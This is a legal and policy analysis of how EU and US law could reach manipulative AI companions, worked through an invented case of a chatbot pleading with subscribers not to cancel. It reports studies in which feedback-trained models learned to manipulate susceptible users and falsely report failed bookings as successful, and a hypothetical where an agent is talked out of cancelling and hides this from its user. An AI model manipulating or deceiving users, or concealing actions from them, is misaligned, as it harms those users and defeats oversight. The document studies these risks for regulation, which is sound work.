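Experiments with people are slow, so researchers also use benchmarks, which give many models the same tests and score the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts and found a dark pattern in 48% of the conversations. The rate for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

It would be wrong to tell a court that chatbots manipulate people 48% of the time. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke dark patterns and did not measure anyone's decisions. One of their six categories was willingness to produce harmful content, which need not manipulate the user. They also could not systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their commercial chatbots. The 14 models they tested are now old, and three of them also acted as judges. Google's judge was more lenient than the other two when rating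 how much Google's models favoured Google.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models for 15 manipulative strategies in 1,000 scenarios, using longer conversations of four turns each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest scores. GPT-5.4 scored lower, despite being about as capable. The benchmark also measured how far the user gave in, but GPT-4o played the user, so no human user made a decision. GPT-4o also judged the conversations, and human annotators checked some of the manipulation scores.

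Four turns may also be too few. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) cites tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which ChatGPT produced a detailed suicide plan after 65 minutes with researchers posing as 13-year-olds. An AI companion's influence may take even longer to develop.

Benchmarks are better evidence of a company's care than of its product's effect on a customer. If an AI companion's score for emotional pressure doubled between two versions and the company released the second without investigating, an authority could use the scores to show that the company had been warned. A lower score for a comparable product suggests that the company could have done better, although the two products may differ in other ways.

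### Tactics that nobody chose

Training can produce manipulation that no employee asked for. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on approval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In conversations resembling therapy, a model learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them from clues about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

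Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to reveal the change. An authority that tested such a model by posing as a confident, independent customer might find nothing wrong. Filtering the training data did not always prevent harm either. In another scenario, models learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model being trained stopped lying but learned to talk users out of making the booking.

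All the users in this early study were simulated and the largest model was small by today's standards, so the result shows what this kind of training can produce, not how any commercial chatbot behaves. Later work supports the more modest claim that training can have manipulative side effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points, and by about 11 when the prompt included the user's belief.

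*Position* (2026) cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models overly flattering. The withdrawal shows that a company can reverse such a change after release, so a company that found a similar problem and left it in place would have trouble arguing that it could do nothing. It doesn't prove that OpenAI had intended the flattery.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its reply, even when that reasoning describes manipulating the user. Williams and colleagues found that their models wrote such text, which mostly presented the manipulation as being for the users' own good. Even if the text did reflect how a model arrived at its reply, it would be evidence about the model, while the law is concerned with the company.

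### Whether knowledge can stand in for purpose

Suppose a companion company tests two versions of its model on real customers. The new version retains more of the customers who start to cancel, and the logs show that it pleads with them. The company then releases it to everyone.

If the managers had read the logs before choosing this version, they knew it kept customers by pleading, and a court could reasonably infer that they wanted it to, even though no employee wrote the pleas. If they looked only at the cancellation figures, they knew that the version kept customers but had not found out how. That would be evidence of carelessness, and purpose would be much harder to prove.

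The difference matters more under some laws than others. Under the UCPD, a court could order the company to stop in either case, and negligence is enough for a fine under the GDPR or EU competition law. Such tests would make it hard to call the pleading incidental under the AI Act's ban. But even knowing that some users might be harmed probably isn't the same as the intentional aim that the Texas AI law requires, because the company could have hoped that they wouldn't be.

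It also matters when the company found out. A team that discovers the pleading in March and removes it in April has behaved very differently from one that leaves it until the autumn. Published research can put companies on notice. Since De Freitas and colleagues published their findings in August 2025, a companion company can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee that emotional replies to a goodbye may keep people talking. It could still argue that nobody had foreseen a more serious harm.

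Relying too heavily on what a company actually knew risks giving an advantage to companies that don't test their products, because they can plead ignorance while companies that test create evidence against themselves. A standard based on what a company should have foreseen reduces that advantage. Authorities could reduce it further by treating a test that led to a correction as evidence of care.

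### What the company's records can prove

An investigator can start without the company's help by posing as a customer. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors repeat the same prompts over time and check whether the replies become more political. This might reveal a new bias before anyone could measure its effect on voters. But Salvi and colleagues warn that conversational systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. A new test account also lacks the year of memories that may make an AI companion's plea effective.

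| Record | What it can help to prove | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts, the operator's standing instructions to the model | That the company told the system to promote, retain or conceal | Tactics the model learned in training |
| Training rewards and data | That the company rewarded approval or longer conversations | Whether it expected manipulation to result |
| A/B tests, which compare versions on real users | The average effect, and what the company knew about it | The messages that caused the effect |
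| Chat logs | What a particular user read before she decided | What she would have done otherwise |
| Internal messages | Why the company released or kept a tactic | Anything employees discussed only in person |

A system prompt can be the most direct evidence of purpose. In the book experiment, the instruction to conceal the persuasion cut the share of people choosing sponsored books from 61.2% to 40.7%. A real company that used such an instruction would be accepting fewer sponsored sales to avoid detection, which would be difficult to explain innocently.

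A/B tests may be even more valuable because they can show both that a design affected customers and that the company knew it did. They involve the company's own customers and real subscriptions, so they avoid many of the objections to academic experiments. If the company assigned versions at random, an authority could compare cancellation rates directly. The records might also show which version an individual claimant received.

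An investigator who had the chat logs and the old model could replay a conversation. Velez and colleagues did something similar when they ran participants' earlier conversations with the persuasive instruction to predict how often it would have produced an argument about basic income. Because chatbots vary their replies, an investigator would need to replay a cancellation many times, both with and without an instruction to retain users. If the pleas disappeared without the instruction, that would suggest the instruction caused them, but not that they changed the user's decision.

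### Who can obtain the records

Authorities have broad powers to demand such material. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can order a company to provide any information they need and get access to its premises and equipment. The European Commission has similar powers in competition cases, including surprise inspections. National authorities that enforce the AI Act can require technical information, buy products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. In cross-border consumer cases, authorities can make test purchases and demand relevant documents and data.

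The Digital Services Act goes further for the largest services. The Commission can require them to explain how they design and test their algorithms, and can order access to their databases. These powers will help the Commission investigate ChatGPT's search function once its additional duties under the Act begin.

In the United States, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents before it sues. Private plaintiffs whose claims survive an early motion to dismiss can usually seek internal documents and question employees through discovery. Most EU countries have no equally broad procedure. A user there can request a copy of her personal data under the GDPR, normally free and within a month. The copy should include her side of the conversations and much of what the companion wrote about her, but not the company's A/B tests or training rewards.

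In an EU collective action, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products also lets courts order disclosure, and lets them presume a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and doesn't cover purely financial losses.

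None of these powers can recover records that no longer exist. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, a category that doesn't include most AI companions. The GDPR limits how long companies may keep personal data, so deleting old chats may be lawful or even required.

Goutbeek argues that enforcement will be almost impossible without systematic monitoring, because the harms occur in private, often outside a product's intended use, and affect users unevenly. Clinical research is also difficult, because studying a chatbot's effects in a clinical setting could make it count as a medical device. Goutbeek proposes independent assessments modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. Regular assessments would create a record before anyone complained. Chatbots would be harder to test than cars, however, because a chatbot may treat a lonely user differently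 from a confident one. Assessors would have to pose as both over weeks of conversation, and repeat the tests whenever the company changed its model.

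## One chatbot case tested under every law

In this invented case, a company sells an AI companion for €10 a month to adults who use it in private, and stores their conversations. When a subscriber presses "cancel", the companion sends her three messages asking her to stay, as the company has instructed it to. The messages mention things she has told it about her life, and everything in them about her is true. A button that completes the cancellation stays on the screen throughout.

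The company first tested the pleading messages on randomly chosen subscribers. Among people who started to cancel, 40% stayed without the messages and 46% stayed with them. For every 100,000 people who start to cancel, the messages therefore keep an extra 6,000 subscribers and bring in an extra €60,000 in the first month, but they cost each of those 6,000 only €10.

### The original case

The AI Act's ban on manipulation probably doesn't apply, because the harm is too small. The company meant to exploit its subscribers' attachment, and its messages changed decisions in its own test. But Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the factors for judging whether harm is significant, and most of them favour the company. Ten euros is a minor loss, a refund reverses it, and nothing suggests that the 6,000 are unusually poor or ill. Only the number of people affected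 counts against the company. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page includes harms that accumulate over time, but someone who stays for two extra years pays only €240 more.

Financial harm can be enough in other cases, such as Freshfields' example of insurers that use AI to exploit people's economic situation and charge lower-income customers more. The companion company could also breach the ban if its chatbot's pleas kept some users in a relationship that was making them seriously ill.

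The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) offers the strongest case because cancelling a subscription is a transactional decision and the authority doesn't have to prove serious harm. The outcome depends on whether three messages that draw on things the user confided amount to undue influence. The company can point to the button. It can also use its own figures to argue that the average consumer seems to have resisted, since about 94 in 100 people did what they would have done anyway.

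But those figures don't decide the case, because the average consumer is a legal standard. The authority could also treat attached subscribers as the group the company targeted. A court would probably find a breach, though a national judge who expects consumers to be fairly robust might not.

Getting the money back is harder. Of the 46,000 people who stayed, about 40,000 would have stayed without the messages. The averages therefore show that the messages influenced only about 13% of those who stayed, and a subscriber who wants her €10 back needs evidence that she was one of them.

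Under the GDPR, the case depends on whether the company had a legal basis for searching intimate conversations for reasons users might stay, and it probably didn't. The 6,000 extra subscribers hardly matter. The breach affects everyone whose conversations the company searched, including the 54,000 who cancelled anyway. Any of them could claim compensation for distress if they can prove it.

EU competition law doesn't apply, because the company has many rivals and no dominant position.

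In the United States, with the same figures in dollars, the FTC would have no deception case because the messages are true. To argue unfairness, it could add up the small losses, but the on-screen button suggests that subscribers could have avoided them. The FTC would probably lose unless it could show that attachment to the chatbot had made the button useless to many subscribers.

### Changing one fact at a time

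Suppose the app is free and earns its money from advertising, so the 6,000 users who stay because of the pleading pay nothing. The UCPD would still cover a decision to keep a free account if other courts and authorities follow the Italian competition authority's reasoning on free chatbots. The authority could order the company to stop, but there would be no subscription fee to refund. The FTC's case would be much weaker, because emotional harm alone doesn't ordinarily count as substantial injury. Under the AI Act, the only harm left to argue would be serious psychological or physical harm.

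In the next version, the app costs €10 again, but the model learned to plead during training without anyone designing it to. The AI Act case still fails for lack of harm. An order under the UCPD is still possible because it doesn't depend on intent, although a fine might be lower. Under Article 13 of the directive, authorities should consider the gravity, scale and duration of a breach, what the trader did to repair the damage, its earlier breaches and what it gained. Intent isn't listed, but authorities can consider other mitigating factors, which might include removing the tactic promptly.

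Suppose the company deletes each conversation when it ends and keeps only billing data. The companion tells everyone the same thing, that it will miss them, and 46% still stay. Most of the GDPR case disappears. The UCPD case is weaker but remains, because a company that keeps no record of what its users said has less power over them and can't bring up an old bereavement. The test results would still show the average effect, but a subscriber who wanted a refund would have no record of what the companion had said unless she had saved it herself.

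Competition law becomes relevant if the company dominates the market for AI companions and its companion steers users to the company's own shop. As with a marketplace's shopping assistant, the case would depend on whether the steering can exclude rival shops. The companion's pleading might also be an abuse, because rival companion apps can't win the subscribers it keeps. The authority would have to show that the pleading went beyond competition on the merits and could weaken those rivals, and 6,000 subscribers might be too few to have that effect.

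In another version, a subscriber tells another company's AI agent to cancel for her. The companion persuades the agent to leave the subscription running, and the agent doesn't tell her. The AI Act's ban refers to distorting a person's behaviour, and an agent isn't a person. The UCPD is also hard to apply, because the subscriber never changed her mind. An authority could argue that the companion's provider had created a disproportionate obstacle to ending the contract, but no court seems to have applied the directive to persuasion aimed at software.

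The FTC's unfairness test fits this version better than the original. It requires an injury the consumer couldn't reasonably avoid but doesn't require a distorted decision, and she could hardly avoid an argument she never saw. The companion may also create a new GDPR problem if it reveals what she told it in confidence to the other company's agent. But she may not need any of these laws if the agent gave clear notice before the argument began, because the contract may already have ended and she could reclaim later payments under ordinary contract law.

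In the last version, the user has no subscription and instead downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and runs it as a companion on her own computer. It pleads with her whenever she talks about deleting it. Her use is purely personal, so she isn't a deployer under the AI Act, and the GDPR exempts her activity too. The developer receives neither her money nor her messages. The AI Act's ban covers AI systems, and the developer published only a model. If she assembled the companion herself, it's hard to say that anyone else provided it. She probably has no legal remedy, but she has more control than a subscriber because she can rewrite the companion's instructions or delete it.

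### When the aim is political

Suppose instead that the companion uses the same intimate tone to urge people to vote no in a national referendum. If it persuades 6 in 100 users, as the pleading did, it would change 6,000 votes for every 100,000 users, which could decide a close result. Yet nobody would have lost money or made a transactional decision. Experiments suggest that covert persuasion usually has a much smaller effect, but the legal difficulty would be the same with 600 votes.

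The most specific law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. A message counts as political advertising if a party, candidate or other political actor is behind it (unless it is purely private or commercial), or if it is "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a legislative process. In both cases, somebody must normally have paid for the message, or produced it in-house or as part of a political advertising campaign.

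The words "liable and designed" set two conditions. Because a message only has to be liable to influence an election, an authority doesn't have to find a voter who changed her mind. The message must also be designed to have that influence. Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026) explain in *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* that a message that happens to influence an election doesn't count if nobody designed it to. A political slant that a model picked up in training therefore probably falls outside the regulation. Nobody has to prove design if the company is acting for a party.

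If a party pays the company, the company becomes a publisher of political advertising. It must label the messages as political, name the sponsor and the referendum, say whether it used targeting, and keep records for seven years. In the three months before the vote, it may not accept sponsors from outside the EU, apart from permanent residents who can vote in the referendum. The regulation covers messages sent "by any means", so messages in private conversations aren't exempt.

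Some of these duties fit a chatbot badly. Publishers must send every online political advertisement to a public European archive within 72 hours. A companion chatbot that writes a different appeal for each user would produce thousands of advertisements, many containing details of somebody's private life. The legislators evidently had in mind advertisements that many people see. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* page last described the archive as still under construction.

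The company needs no label if nobody pays and its owner opposes the referendum proposal, because under the regulation's preamble in-house activities are relevant only to the chapter on targeting. The company could not avoid that chapter by calling the companion's messages personal opinions, which are exempt, because that exemption is for people who speak for themselves.

The targeting rules apply to online political advertising that uses personal data to choose its audience. The company must have collected the data from the user herself and have her explicit consent to use it specifically for political advertising. It may not profile her using sensitive data, such as her political opinions or health, even if she agrees. This is stricter than the GDPR, under which explicit consent can be enough. Bressanelli and Bernardi add that dark patterns must not influence her choice about consent, so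 the companion couldn't plead with her to consent.

It's less certain that these rules cover a companion that talks to everyone about the referendum but adapts its arguments to each person. The definition of targeting concerns who receives an advertisement, but the preamble says targeting usually involves tailored content. An appeal written for one user also reaches only her, so the rules should apply. The European Data Protection Board could settle the point in its guidelines on political targeting, which it had not yet published when it reported in June on its consultation with interested groups (EDPB, 2026).

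If the owner gives every user the same message, without using personal data to select anyone, neither the labelling rules nor the targeting rules apply. Even when those rules apply, the regulation does not restrict the content of political advertisements. It therefore allows a companion to tell a user that voting yes would break its heart, provided that the company labels the message where required and uses her data lawfully.

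Fines for breaching the labelling and sponsorship rules can reach 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. Data protection authorities enforce the targeting rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum. How quickly authorities act may matter more than the size of the fine, since a fine after the referendum doesn't change the result. In the last month before a vote, most companies must answer an authority's request for information within 48 hours. Small companies must answer without undue delay and, where possible, before the vote.

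Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU shortly before the regulation applied, and Google complained that the definition was too broad to apply reliably at scale. Bressanelli and Bernardi report that political advertisements still appeared on large platforms during Hungary's parliamentary election campaign. A chatbot operator trying to evade the rules would be harder to catch, because outsiders can't see its conversations.

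### The results side by side

Each row applies one law to one version of the case, except the last, which covers all of them. For the altered versions, the table uses the law that the change affects most or that offers the best chance of a remedy.

| Version and law | Actor | Intent | Effect | Harm | Dominance | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, AI Act ban | Provider | Irrelevant | Probably enough | Too small | Irrelevant | Probably none |
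| Original, UCPD | Trader | Irrelevant to an order | Probably enough | Matters only for compensation | Irrelevant | Order and fine; refunds need individual proof |
| Original, GDPR | Controller | Fine needs intent or negligence | Irrelevant to the breach | Matters only for compensation | Irrelevant | Order, fine, compensation |
| Original, Article 102 | Company with many rivals | Fine needs intent or negligence | Too little effect on rivals | No clear harm to competition | Missing | None |
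| Original, FTC unfairness | Business | Irrelevant | Users could probably avoid the loss | Small losses add up | Irrelevant | Probably none |
| Free app, UCPD | Trader | Irrelevant to an order | User keeps a free account | No fee to refund | Irrelevant | Order and fine |
| Learned tactic, UCPD | Trader | May reduce the fine | Probably enough | As in the original | Irrelevant | Order, perhaps a smaller fine |
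| No stored conversations, UCPD | Trader | Irrelevant to an order | Pressure is harder to prove | As in the original | Irrelevant | Order, if the pressure is strong enough |
| Dominant company with a shop, Article 102 | Dominant company | Fine needs intent or negligence | Must be able to exclude rivals | Harm to competition is enough | Present | Order, fine, damages |
| Political aim, political advertising regulation | Sponsor, publisher or data controller | Design matters unless a political actor is behind the message | Message must be able to influence a vote | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Order and fine |
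| Another company's agent, FTC unfairness | Business | Irrelevant | User could hardly avoid the loss | Small losses add up | Irrelevant | Order |
| Open-weight model at home, all laws | No company in the conversation | Nobody's | Possible | Possible | None | Probably none |

### When two authorities pursue the same conduct

In the original case, a consumer authority could fine the company for pressuring subscribers, and a data protection authority could fine it for searching their conversations, without either having to wait for the other. More specific EU rules on unfair practices override the UCPD only where the two conflict. There is no conflict here, because the company can obey both the UCPD and data protection law by not sending the messages.

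The main limit is Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Volkswagen Group Italia and Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2023) explains how this rule affects consumer law. In 2016 the Italian competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million for selling diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests and for advertising them as clean. In 2018, while Volkswagen was challenging that fine, a German prosecutor's office fined it €1 billion for failing to supervise the software's development. Volkswagen paid and gave up its right to appeal, so the German fine became final first. Volkswagen then argued that the Italian fine was unlawful.

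The Court of Justice held that a consumer-law fine counts as a criminal penalty if it serves to punish and is severe, even if national law calls it administrative. The rule against punishing the same conduct twice can then prevent a fine from standing, even if it was imposed first, when another authority's decision becomes final before it. The facts must be identical, not just similar, but the rule can apply even if the two authorities enforce different laws or protect different interests. The Court pointed out that poor supervision in Germany is different conduct from selling and advertising cars in Italy, but left the Italian court to decide whether the facts were the same.

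The companion company would argue that using what people confided to keep them subscribed was a single act. The authorities could answer that searching conversations and sending messages are separate acts. That answer is strongest if the data protection case concerns the search and would be the same had the company never sent a message. If both authorities punish the company for the same messages, the company has a strong argument.

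Even then, EU law sometimes allows two penalties. They must have a basis in legislation, and the two sets of laws must pursue different aims. The Court also requires that the combined penalties not be an excessive burden, that clear rules let the company predict that it could face both, and that the authorities coordinate their cases and bring them close together in time. Volkswagen's Italian fine was only 0.5% of the German one, so the burden was not excessive. However, the authorities appeared not to have coordinated their cases, and the Court refused to relax that condition merely because cooperation across borders is difficult.

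A failed case can also obstruct a later one, because the rule also protects anyone who has been finally acquitted. Suppose an AI Act authority first seeks a fine for the pleading and loses on the merits because €10 isn't significant harm. The company could then argue that the consumer authority may not fine it for the same messages, even though the UCPD doesn't require significant harm. The authority with the strongest case should therefore usually go first, or the authorities should at least agree on who punishes what.

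The rule limits punishment, so it leaves other remedies largely intact. One authority can order the company to stop pleading, and another can order it to stop searching old conversations. Subscribers can also claim compensation, because a measure that only repairs damage isn't a criminal penalty.

Coordination is easiest between consumer authorities, which have an EU network for cross-border cases and must take account of fines that other member states have imposed for the same breach. That network doesn't cover data protection or AI authorities. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) warn of fragmented regulation where several authorities have powers but no robust way to coordinate them. They recommend joint guidance and coordinated enforcement. Ireland offers a small model, having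 divided responsibility for the political advertising regulation among its electoral, media and data protection commissions. Its rules provide for an agreement between them on how to cooperate.

American companies have less protection against parallel cases. The constitutional ban on double jeopardy covers criminal punishment, while the FTC and state attorneys general generally bring civil consumer cases. The same conduct could lead to a federal order and several state penalties unless the company negotiates a joint settlement.
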